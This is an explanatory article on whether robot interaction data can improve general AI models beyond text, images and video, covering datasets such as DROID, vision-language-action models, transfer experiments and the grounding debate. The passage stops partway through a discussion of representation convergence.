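# Whether robot data can improve AI systems beyond what text and images provide

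## What robot data contains and what would count as an improvement

General AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn mostly from text, images and video on the web. Robot data is recorded while a robot acts in the physical world. It combines camera images with the robot's own movements, the state of its gripper and sometimes the forces at its hand. Laboratories and companies collect it to teach robots. It is unclear whether it would also make general models better at tasks that involve no robot, such as judging from a photograph whether a stack of plates will topple. Some researchers think models can learn things from physical interaction that they cannot learn from the web. Others think text, images and video are enough, and a third group thinks physical data matters but doubts that it has to come from robots.

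### What one trajectory holds

The unit of robot data is the trajectory, a single recording of a task from start to end. A fairly typical example is *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 76,000 trajectories (about 350 hours). Fifty people at 13 institutions recorded it, all using the same model of robot arm. A collector wheels the arm into a kitchen or an office, sets up the cameras and enters the tasks that the scene allows. The software picks one of them at random. The collector then steers the robot through the task (teleoperation), using the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset.

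Fifteen times a second the system stores a time step, which contains:

- images from three stereo cameras, two beside the arm and one on its wrist, at 1280 by 720 pixels;
- the position and velocity of each of the arm's seven joints;
- the position and orientation of the hand in space (six numbers) and the speed at which these change (six more);
- how far the gripper is open, and how fast it is opening or closing.

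The system also logs the commands sent to the arm, the camera placement and whether the attempt succeeded. The release includes about 16,000 failed attempts, marked as failures. Crowd workers later write one to three instructions for each successful trajectory, such as "put the apple in the pot."

Apart from images, the robot's state at each time step is 28 numbers. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a robot model, uses a filtered copy of DROID with 74,604 trajectories and 17,758,044 time steps, or about 238 steps (16 seconds) per trajectory. An average trajectory therefore has fewer than 7,000 numbers describing the robot's body and about 1,400 images, counting both lenses of every camera. Whatever robot data has that the web lacks is mostly in those few thousand numbers.

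DROID has no force readings. Most public datasets offer only images and the robot's own joint and gripper state, according to *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025). *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 robot datasets, of which 16 include force, torque or touch in some form. None of the ten from before 2023 does. The robot in *ForceVLA2* (2026) has a sensor at the hand that measures force and torque along three axes, 300 times a second. A sensor there measures the total load but cannot detect where on the fingertip the contact lies or whether the object has begun to slip. *HapTile* (2026) identifies this as the common limitation of the large datasets that include force. For now, only a minority of datasets could teach a model about weight and friction through touch.

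A captioned photograph of a hand holding a kettle shows one moment and attaches a sentence to it. A web video of someone pouring tea also shows change over time, as the kettle tilts and the cup fills. But the video has no joint angles, grip width or commands, so a model can only infer what the arm did. A robot trajectory records each command and its result a fraction of a second apart. Human interaction data falls between web video and robot trajectories. It consists of recordings of people handling objects, made with head cameras, sensor gloves or hand-held grippers. Hand-held grippers record the gripper's motion, but Ye and colleagues note that researchers still have to reconstruct movements from head-camera footage.

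### From vision-language models to vision-language-action models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Like a language model, it produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and learns by predicting the next token. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how a robot recording becomes a similar training example. The model receives the camera images and the robot's state at one moment and predicts the next movements. The training program compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

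A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that has gone through this further training and can output movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the aim of the training as

max over θ of the average of log π_θ(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_t, ℓ)

Here o_t stands for the images and joint positions at time t, ℓ for the instruction, and a_t to a_{t+H} for the next movements in the recording. π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to those movements. If the movements are replaced with words, this is the training objective of an ordinary language model, so a single network can learn to predict both.

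The name VLA comes from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which divides the range of each movement into 256 equal steps and writes a movement as a row of whole numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first number is a flag for ending the episode, the next three shift the hand along three axes, three more rotate it, and the last sets the gripper. Each number is an action token, which the model predicts as it would a word. Later designs often output continuous movements instead. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) starts from a 3-billion-parameter VLM and sends motor commands up to 50 times a second, compared with one to three for the largest version of RT-2.

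### Three directions of transfer

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another kind. It can go from web data to robots, from one robot to another, or from robot data to tasks that don't involve a robot. Most of the literature is about web data helping robots, and its results are easy to mistake for evidence about whether robot data helps with other tasks.

In the classic case, Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2, which is built on a VLM, with RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same robot data without one. On familiar tasks, RT-2 succeeded 91 to 93% of the time and RT-1 92%. With new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. However, RT-1 has only 35 million parameters, against 12 or 55 billion for RT-2, so this comparison mixes the effect of web data with that of size. A cleaner comparison holds the size at 5 billion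 parameters. In unfamiliar settings, that model succeeded 9% of the time when training started from random weights and 42% when it started from web-trained weights. Keeping web data in the mixture during robot training raised the 42% to 44%, and raised the success rate of the 55-billion-parameter version from 52% to 63%.

RT-2 applied knowledge of objects and words from its text and image training to robot control, but it gained no new motions from that training. It could put a strawberry in the bowl with the other fruit, although no robot recording had shown this. It failed at wiping with a towel and at picking things up by the handle, and in one test it let a pen roll off the table.

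The π0.5 experiments, two years later, had mixed results. Black and colleagues trained a household robot on a mixture that included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, recordings from other robots, and web images with captions and questions. They then removed one data source at a time and tested the model in rooms it had never encountered. Removing the web data caused no statistically significant change in performance on four household chores, but performance fell significantly when the robot had to pick out kinds of objects absent from its recordings and when the model had to choose the next step of a chore. The null result on chores does not show that web data is useless to robots, because the model in every run began as a VLM that had already learned from the web, and the experiment measures only what more web data adds afterwards.

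The same experiments show transfer between robots. Removing the recordings from other robots made the household robot significantly worse at the chores, and removing both sets of recordings made it worse still. This matters a good deal to people building robots, but it has no bearing on whether robot data helps a model with photographs or physics problems. RT-2's success with the strawberry has no bearing on that either, because captions helping a robot find fruit is no reason to expect joint angles to help a chatbot reason about levers. Only transfer from robots to tasks without a robot is at issue here, and it needs its own evidence.

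### Three ways to feed robot data to a general model

The most direct way to use robot data is to train a model to output movements as action tokens alongside text, as RT-2 does. Because the same weights produce both, what the model learns from predicting movements could in principle affect its answers. The model could also lose earlier abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. To guard against this, *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reserves 3.4% of its training tokens for general image and text data.

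Another route turns the sensor readings into questions and answers. If the gripper closes and its reading stops at four centimetres instead of zero, something about that wide must be between the fingers. A program can then pair the camera image from that moment with the question of whether the robot is holding anything and the answer "yes", without human labelling. Robo2VLM is a question set of this type. Brohan and colleagues did something similar for a small tabletop version of RT-2, which learned to work out from the images where the arm was, how much time separated two frames and whether an attempt had succeeded. ShareRobot, one of the sets in the training mixture of *RDT2* (2026), has over a million question-answer pairs about planning a task, where to take hold of an object and the path of the hand. *SPARC* (2026) trains a small VLM with spatial annotations from robot demonstrations,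 again without human labelling. The resulting training data is ordinary text about images, so it fits any VLM, but the model learns only what the questions cover.

The recordings can also be used to train a model to predict the next video frames, or a compressed description of them, from the frames so far. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, uses the term "world-action models" for systems that predict future observations and actions together. If the model gets only the frames, a trajectory is just more video, and rather repetitive. If it also gets the motor commands, it must predict how the scene will look after a given movement, such as the hand moving five centimetres to the left. Web video seldom includes anything equivalent to those commands.

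### Measuring the gain

By any of these routes, the obvious experiment is to test a model, train it on robot data and test it again. That overstates what the robot data did. A fair measure is

gain = score after adding robot data − score after adding the same amount of other data

where both runs start from the same model and the test involves no robot. Some invented numbers show the difference.

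| Model | Questions answered correctly (invented) |
|---|---|
| Before any extra training | 60% |
| After adding robot data | 66% |
| After adding the same amount of other images and text | 64% |

Robot data raises the model's score six points above the untouched model but only two points above the model trained on other data, so its gain is two points. The other four points would have come from almost any extra training, perhaps because the model saw more images or got used to the form of the questions. If the other data had brought the model to 67%, the gain would be minus one, even though the model improved after robot training. On a test of 400 questions, a two-point gain amounts to eight questions, and chance alone gives a score of 64% a standard error of about 2.4 points.

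Robot researchers already run comparisons with this structure. Khazatsky and colleagues trained robot controllers that differed only in their data: demonstrations of the task alone, the same demonstrations mixed half and half with DROID, or the same demonstrations mixed half and half with a pool of older robot datasets. Controllers trained with DROID succeeded about 20% more often on average than those trained with the older data. Black and colleagues varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104 and set the length of training so that every model trained on the same number of distinct samples. Both studies measured a robot's success at chores. Tests without a robot can use the same design, but the results don't carry over to them.

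The formula leaves two choices open, and they can change the sign of the result. The first is how to measure "the same amount" of data. DROID contains an enormous number of images, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the whole collection covers 564 scenes, so an equal number of web photographs would show far more of the world. An experimenter could instead hold constant the tokens, the training steps or the money spent. The second choice is which data to compare against. Random captioned images are a weak baseline, and questions about spatial relations in ordinary photographs are a stronger one. Including human interaction data would help test whether useful physical data has to come from robots, which a gain over captions alone can't show.

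A test can closely resemble the training data or differ greatly from it. Tests of near transfer use new questions about robot scenes, such as which object the gripper will reach first or where it should grasp a mug. Roboticists call this embodied reasoning, and several of the tests in *SPARC* are of this kind, as names like RoboSpatial and RoboRefIt suggest. Tests of far transfer use ordinary photographs, physics word problems, or plain text. Near gains are easier to get, but they may only show that the model has become familiar with how grippers and tabletops look. A far gain would be much better evidence that acting in the world teaches something general. Averaging the two kinds of test can hide this difference. If they are weighted equally, a gain of eight points on robot scenes and none on anything else becomes four points overall, which looks like a modest general improvement.

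## The case that physical interaction teaches what text and images cannot

People who expect robot data to improve general models think that acting on the world teaches something that descriptions and pictures leave out. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) states a strong version of this view: "motor experience is our way to get access to the world." If that is right, a model trained on web data has learned about the world only second-hand.

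The case rests on four separate arguments. First, words have to connect to things before they mean anything. Second, the web seldom records quantities such as force and weight. Third, someone who acts can tell what the action caused, while a spectator sees only what happened. Fourth, someone who acts soon learns when a guess is wrong. Advocates often treat these as one argument, but any of them can hold without the others. They also lead to different conclusions about whether a robot has to do the acting and whether the benefit would extend beyond handling objects.

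### Words that lead only to other words

The oldest reason concerns grounding, the link between a symbol, such as a word, and the thing in the world it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a system that only manipulates symbols according to their shapes could know what they mean. He gave the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have managed something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, because every definition would lead only to more symbols and never to the things they stand for.

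He also sketched a solution. A learner keeps copies of what its senses receive, which let it tell two horses apart. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. It can combine names learned this way to define others, such as "zebra" for a horse with stripes. Harnad suggested using a neural network to learn the features. Today's vision-language models are roughly networks that learn to name what is in an image, and nothing in his sketch requires a robot arm. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he was in any case criticizing only symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

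Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the problem to language models. They separate form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression e to an intention i that a speaker can use e to convey. A model that learns by predicting text is trained on an enormous number of expressions but no intentions, so they conclude that no amount of text can teach it the pairing.

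In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns to predict the replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can offer only vague praise, because it has never connected the words "coconut" or "rope" with objects. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help.

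Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Models have improved a great deal since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants with several tries at each. On the text-only questions, the nine best models got 83 to 97% of the groups right on every try. Those scores are hard to reconcile with an octopus that can only make small talk. They don't refute Bender and Koller, though, because these models also learned from images, and Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from text combined with "grounding data of some kind", such as photographs.

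Researchers still disagree about whether text alone falls short. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded, while *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models trained separately on words, images and sound arrive at similar structures.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, make a fuller case for going beyond images. They rank what a model can learn from in five "world scopes": a curated body of text, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment (acting in an environment) and social life. They also give examples of questions that a model limited to a lower scope should get wrong. A model trained only on text should have trouble deciding whether a driver chose a compact parking space because it looked "big" or "small" enough. A model trained on endless video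 should be able to answer "Will this car fit through that tunnel?" but not whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown either.

The frisbee question, however, is a poor test of embodiment, because anyone who has thrown both plates can describe the difference in writing, and a model can then read that description. The case for learning by acting is therefore strongest for experiences that people don't write down. Bisk and colleagues also count an agent in a simulated house or an on-screen maze as embodied, so by their definition a robot is only one of several options.

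Evidence from children has a similar limit. Bender and Koller cite a 2007 experiment by Kuhl in which infants learning English picked up the distinctive sounds of Mandarin from a few sessions with a live speaker but not from television or radio. The broadcasts lacked a person who responded to the child, and a robot arm sorting apples into pots doesn't provide one either.

Grounding connects words to the things they mean, so a lack of it would affect everything a general model does with language. But captioned photographs already make this connection, so grounding is the weakest of the four reasons to use a robot.

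### Two boxes that look the same

Force is one of the things people seldom write down. Take two sealed boxes of the same size and colour on a floor without friction. A push of 10 newtons, about the force it takes to hold up a one-kilogram bag of flour, accelerates one box at 5 m/s² and the other at 1 m/s². Since force equals mass times acceleration,

mass of the first box = 10 ÷ 5 = 2 kg

mass of the second box = 10 ÷ 1 = 10 kg

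A photograph of the boxes shows neither their motion nor the force on them, and a video shows only the motion. After one second of pushing, the first box has moved 2.5 metres and the second half a metre, so a viewer who knows the size of the floor tiles can work out both accelerations. But the viewer can't work out the masses without knowing how hard each box was pushed. If the second box got a push of only 2 newtons instead of 10, its mass would be 2 kg, the same as the first box's. A robot that measures force records the 10 newtons along with the motion, and dividing the force by the acceleration gives the mass.

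Video reveals more about mass when objects act on each other. If one box slides into another, they push on each other equally hard, and the ratio of their changes in speed gives the ratio of their masses. A viewer could learn that one box is five times as heavy as the other, but to work out the masses in kilograms, the viewer needs one known force or weight, such as a reading on a kitchen scale in the shot.

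A photograph may not show how big an object is, since a doll's chair can look just like a full-sized one. A robot records the position of its hand in metres, so its data can be used to measure the objects it touches. Depth cameras and pairs of lenses a known distance apart also measure distance, without touch.

In practice, most robot data would not show the difference between the boxes any better than the video does, because most datasets, including DROID, lack force readings. An arm that moves its hand along a set path would push both boxes at nearly the same speed, and the extra eight kilograms would appear, if at all, as a slight lag between the command and the movement. The sensor also doesn't have to be on a robot, since a person can wear a glove that measures pressure. The missing quantities are therefore a good reason to want recordings made with instruments, but only a weak reason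 to want robots.

The benefit would also have limits. Every physics textbook gives the law that links force and mass, and a word problem states its numbers, so a model can solve the problem of the two boxes on paper without having pushed anything. It lacks the ability to estimate quantities from how things look, such as how heavy a full kettle of a given size is likely to be, or how hard one can squeeze a paper cup before it buckles. Shops publish the weights of what they sell, which covers part of this gap, but hardly anyone publishes the grip force that crushes a cup. Force data might therefore improve a model's estimates from photographs, which would be useful even without a robot, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the model's algebra.

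### Pushing instead of watching

On a floor with friction, a single push isn't enough to determine a box's mass. If a 10-newton push accelerates a box at 1 m/s², the box could be lighter with more friction or heavier with less. A harder push would distinguish the two, because the lighter box would accelerate more.

| Possible box | Friction | Acceleration at 10 newtons | Acceleration at 20 newtons |
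|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | none | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 2 kg | 8 newtons | 1 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

A spectator has to hope that somebody pushes the box again with a different force, while an agent can simply do it.

Choosing its own actions also helps a model separate the effect of an action from people's reasons for taking it. Suppose experienced workers in a frictionless warehouse push a 2 kg box with 4 newtons and a 10 kg box with 20 newtons, so both accelerate at 2 m/s². Even if recordings of the warehouse included the exact forces, a model that learned from them and couldn't tell the boxes apart by sight would find that five times the force made no difference to the motion. The workers knew which box was heavy and adjusted their push, which hides the effect of the force. An agent that pushed every box with 10 newtons would see the effect immediately, because the light box would accelerate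 at 5 m/s² and the heavy one at 1 m/s².

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, bases his whole research programme on this distinction. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and can "predict the next state of the world that will result from this action". A viewer learns the probability of the next state given only the current one. LeCun wants systems to learn how that probability also depends on the action, because planning requires it.

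Robot recordings have an advantage over video because they contain the action. But in a teleoperated dataset a person chose the action, as the warehouse worker did. An operator who can see that a mug is full will tilt it less, and the recording doesn't separate the effect of the tilt from the operator's judgement. DROID's software picks the task at random, but the operator chooses how to carry it out. A model trained on such data is still learning from someone else's choices. To get the full advantage of physical interaction, a system has to choose its own actions and sometimes try things that a skilled person wouldn't.

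Such a system needn't be a robot. A program that edits code, runs it and reads the error message also intervenes and sees the result. The simulated houses of Bisk and colleagues let a system do the same with objects, as far as the simulation is accurate. Looking can also be a form of action. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets tasks that involve scanning an image or tracing a path through it, such as counting connected regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, answered 9 of the 85 test items correctly (10.6%), though all six have since had successors. If the models did badly because they take in the picture without deciding where to look next, the remedy might be to let them zoom and crop, which costs much less than a robot arm.

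Of the arguments for physical interaction, the one about intervention is in principle the most likely to matter for general reasoning, because the difference between causation and correlation is the same in medicine as in a warehouse. But a robot learns only about the kinds of causes it can produce with its gripper. Advocates offer no measurement of far transfer, such as whether training on a million examples of pushing would improve a model's judgement about a drug trial.

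### Finding out that a guess was wrong

Suppose a robot judges by appearance that a box weighs 2 kg. It pushes with 10 newtons, expects an acceleration of 5 m/s², and measures 1. Ignoring friction, it can correct its estimate to 10 kg without anyone labeling the data. Advocates contrast this with learning from text, where a model checks its predictions only against what somebody wrote. If most writers share a mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it.

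*Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* (jimchris, 2026), a talk from May, develops this into a theory of learning in which pretraining gives an agent priors and experience lets it improve. The talk describes an experience as a closed loop in which an agent observes, acts, receives the next observation, uses some resources and may get feedback or a human correction. These experiences differ greatly in value. Ten thousand repetitions of an easy success may add little, while a single failure followed by a correction and a recovery may add much more.

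However, video prediction offers much of the same correction. If a model predicts that a dropped glass will bounce, the next frames show it shattering. Watching is enough to correct this kind of error. Acting adds only the choice of what to test, which is the advantage of intervention already described.

The usual way of training on robot data also discards most of the correction. It penalizes a vision-language-action model for moving differently from the operator, but not for underestimating the box's weight, unless that error changes the movement. The model learns from the unexpected physical result only if training also requires it to predict what the cameras or force sensors will record after each command. The world-action models surveyed by Kadam and Parsa predict future observations in this way.

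If jimchris is right, this reason even counts against adding stored recordings to a general model. The talk concludes that no fixed dataset will suffice for robots in an open world, because small changes in an object, a gripper or the lighting keep producing situations that the data didn't cover, so robots must keep learning from what happens to them. That supports letting deployed machines learn, but a trajectory recorded last year can't correct a chatbot's guess this year, except in the way all training data does. The benefit jimchris expects is also that robots will handle objects better, and the talk makes no claim about answering questions in words.

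### What LeCun, Li and the robotics laboratories claim

The best-known advocates of learning from the physical world mostly don't propose training mainly on robot data. All of them have companies that depend on the broader idea.

At Brown, LeCun described current AI systems as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a Paris conference that summer, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial sensor data. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks the reasoning itself consists of manipulating symbols.

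His main quantitative argument compares a child with a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. The child has therefore received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

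The calculation has two weak points. Raw bytes are a poor measure of what a child can learn, since a child staring at a wall receives them at the same rate, and LeCun himself grants that the stream is redundant. More importantly for robot data, the calculation counts only what the child sees. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun says that children learn about gravity and motion by watching, and that AMI's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen. AMI's method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details such as the path of each droplet in a splash. Gamble adds that a system can learn such knowledge from video without action labels. So LeCun needs actions for planning, but his evidence about how much there is to learn supports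 training on video.

His claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions at all is too strong. One category in Humanity's First Exam requires tracking where objects are through a sequence of moves. In the broader set of spatial questions that includes this category, GPT-6.2 Astra got 90.1% of the question groups right on all 16 tries.

Fei-Fei Li, who created the image collection ImageNet and now runs the company World Labs, takes a milder view. Her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds* calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". Li reports that the best multimodal models rarely do better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, cannot navigate mazes and fail to predict basic physics. Like LeCun, she wants world models, and one of her three requirements is that they take an action as input and return the next state of the world.

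Li goes further than the others and claims that this would help thought in general. She says spatial intelligence drives reasoning "even on the most abstract topics". Her examples are Eratosthenes, who calculated the Earth's circumference from the angle of a shadow, and Watson and Crick, who found the structure of DNA by moving metal plates around until they fitted. The DNA case does involve handling objects, but Eratosthenes needed two facts and some geometry, which fit into a paragraph of text. Both stories are about people, and neither shows that a model would reason better after training on physical data.

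Li ranks internet images and video first among sources of data, since they already exist in huge quantities, and supplements them with synthetic data, depth and touch. Her company, World Labs, has since moved closer to robots, but through simulation. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses its purchase of SceniX, which builds simulations for training robots.

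Robotics companies make the most direct claim for physical interaction itself. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes models trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines manipulating real objects. The company reports that the error in predicting the next movement on a new task falls steadily with the amount of such data, according to the formula

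L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of trajectories in the first round of training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each task. If α were 0.5, for example, four times the data would halve the error. Larger models also kept improving on data that a one-billion-parameter model could no longer absorb. Generalist AI calls the resulting ability "physical commonsense", but every measurement is of predicted movements or of robots completing tasks such as building with Lego and packing food. The company reports no test in which the model answers a question. These results make it plausible that interaction data contains regularities a large model can learn, and they leave open whether such regularities help with anything except movement.

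Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, suggests that language models may do so well without physical interaction because they learn to copy human thinking from its written traces, and may not learn how the world works at all. He makes this argument in an essay from his newsletter *Learning and Control*, quoted at length on Hacker News. It would explain why models trained to predict video have so far achieved less than models trained to predict words. Video's weaker results count against LeCun's argument from byte counts, because video has supplied the bytes without producing the same intelligence. If Levine is right, a model without its own experience would do well where people have already done the thinking and badly where they haven't. In Heater (2026), *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, Levine proposes systems that keep improving from real-world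 experience, again with the aim of building better robots.

### The perception errors in Humanity's First Exam

The newest models still show the weakness Li described in 2025, though it has shrunk. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four variants, and the strictest score counts a group only if the model answers all four variants correctly four times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this measure, and the fifth best scored 80.5%. The top five were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try.

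Most of the remaining errors are visual. Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it classified 73% as failures of visual perception. A second model put the share at 72%. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Some of this reflects the test's design, since 58% of the questions include an image and the team kept only questions that some model had already failed. But among the candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%), while the models showed the reverse pattern.

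Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its strict score on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while its score on mathematical and rule-based questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. If the model has misread the picture, reasoning longer in words doesn't correct the mistake. This fits the claim that vision contributes something that skill with language can't replace.

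Robot data would not necessarily supply it. A trajectory's joint angles and gripper widths don't teach a model to count mugs or identify the colours of the letters in a neon sign, which is another of the published questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also suggests this. Before GPT-6 Astra joined the comparison, eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in all three runs. The shared failure rate was 62% for counting and 37% for recognising text, two skills that a robot arm hardly practises. Li suspects that errors of this type arise because current models cut images and video into one- or two-dimensional sequences, which in her view makes it needlessly hard to count the chairs in a short video. If she is right, changing the models' design would help more than adding data of any kind.

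The scores are also rising fast. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strict score on visual questions rose from 73.9% to 90.2%, and between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 it rose from 30.5% to 62.4%. Kelly and colleagues tested finished models, so we can't tell from their results which training changes produced the gains. But a gap that halves between two versions doesn't look like a fixed limit on what a model can learn.

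Robot data is more likely to help with errors of position and direction, because recordings that pair each image with the hand's position in metres give a model many examples of where things are. It may also help with hidden objects, because a camera on the wrist often sees what the one beside the arm cannot. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Kelly et al., 2026), 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models were due to perception, 41% to inferring what an image implies without showing it, and 5% to abstract reasoning. Hidden objects were involved in 16% of the failures. Misjudged sizes and hidden quantities were also among the causes, and they are the errors closest to the problem of the two boxes. The most common causes were overlooking the decisive clue in the picture (21%) and mistaking one object or person for another (20%), and a varied collection of photographs would probably help more with those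 than robot data.

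## The case that text, images and video are enough

People who doubt that general models need robot data accept that pushing a box reveals its mass, but they think the web already contains most of what a model would learn from the push, in a less direct form. People have written about what they lifted, spilled and burned their fingers on, and photographs and videos show much of the rest. On this view, a general model has an enormous amount of second-hand experience of the physical world, and larger models will make fewer of the remaining mistakes.

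The hardest test of this idea is to train a model on text alone. If that model can learn how colours relate to each other or where cities lie, a model that also has photographs needs robot data even less.

### Colours, compass points and cities

Colour suits such a test because psychologists have measured how it looks to people. In CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour map, the distance between two colours matches how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) placed 18 common English colour words in CIELAB, using the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples. They then put the words into simple sentences about objects, ran the sentences through BERT, a language model trained only on text, and recorded the vector (a list of numbers) it produced for each colour word.

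Next they ranked the pairs of colours by similarity in CIELAB and in BERT, and compared the two rankings. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the best layer of BERT scored 0.24. This resemblance is weak, but it disappeared when they shuffled the colours. The score also rose with model size, from 0.08 in the smallest BERT they tried. However, fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, so much of the resemblance comes from which words occur near each other. In a preliminary check, two models that had also learned from images or video did about as well as the text-only ones.

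In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested language models on directions. They drew small text grids of zeros with a single 1, and labelled each grid by the position of the 1, such as "northeast". The prompt gave a model examples of some directions, such as north and east, and the model then had to name others, such as south and west. Since a model might have memorised similar grids from the web, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole compass, so that the label "north" might belong to the east side. A model that has learned how the directions relate to each other should still be able to name them. As a control, they also assigned the labels at random, which destroys these relations.

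GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, named the unseen direction correctly 30% of the time on the normal compass, 29% on the rotated ones and 8% with random labels. Guessing among the eight directions gives 13%. GPT-3 got at least one of three attempts right about 60% of the time on both the normal and the rotated compasses. The GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on their first attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra gets most of the spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam right, but it was also trained on images, so its score doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

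The clearest evidence comes from geography. Cities that are close together tend to appear in the same texts, and an early method that counted how often they appeared together reproduced a map of the United States, according to *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024). In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and recorded the internal activations. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that converts activations into latitude and longitude, to some of the places and tested it on the others. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe explained 91% of the variation in position. The same method explained 84% of the variation in the year historical figures died and 75% in the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines.

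A probe that predicts cities' locations from a model's activations could score well even if the model represented only which country each city is in. The probe could learn where each country lies and place every city at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole countries when they fitted the probe. Its error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random placement gives 0.5. The probe placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right spot, which they take as weak evidence that the model itself contains the map.

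For places in New York City, the probe explained only 36% of the variation. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a poor result there, because few people write about most of those places. People write even less about the force needed to crush a paper cup. Colours, compass points and cities also form fixed arrangements, which a model can learn without knowing what happens when somebody pushes something. Gurnee and Tegmark say that such maps are only an ingredient of a model of cause and effect. These studies weaken the claim that text connects words only to other words, but they barely address the arguments about force and intervention.

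### Whether models trained on different data converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks, whether trained on text or images, converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. If so, it matters little which of the two a model learns from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Here the shadows are text and images.

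To measure similarity, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model that had never had images as input did the same with each caption. For each picture they found the ten other pictures with the closest vectors, and for each caption the ten closest captions. The score for item i is the overlap between the two lists,

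s_i = (number of items on both lists) ÷ 10

and the score for a pair of models is the average over all items. Suppose the vision model's ten nearest pictures to a lighthouse and the language model's ten nearest captions have two items in common. The score for the lighthouse is then 0.2. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it scored against the vision models, but the highest scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that amounts to strong agreement with some noise or to poor agreement.

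They also give a theoretical reason for convergence. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way. Some training methods teach a model to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The similarity such a model learns between observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a | b) ÷ P(a) ]

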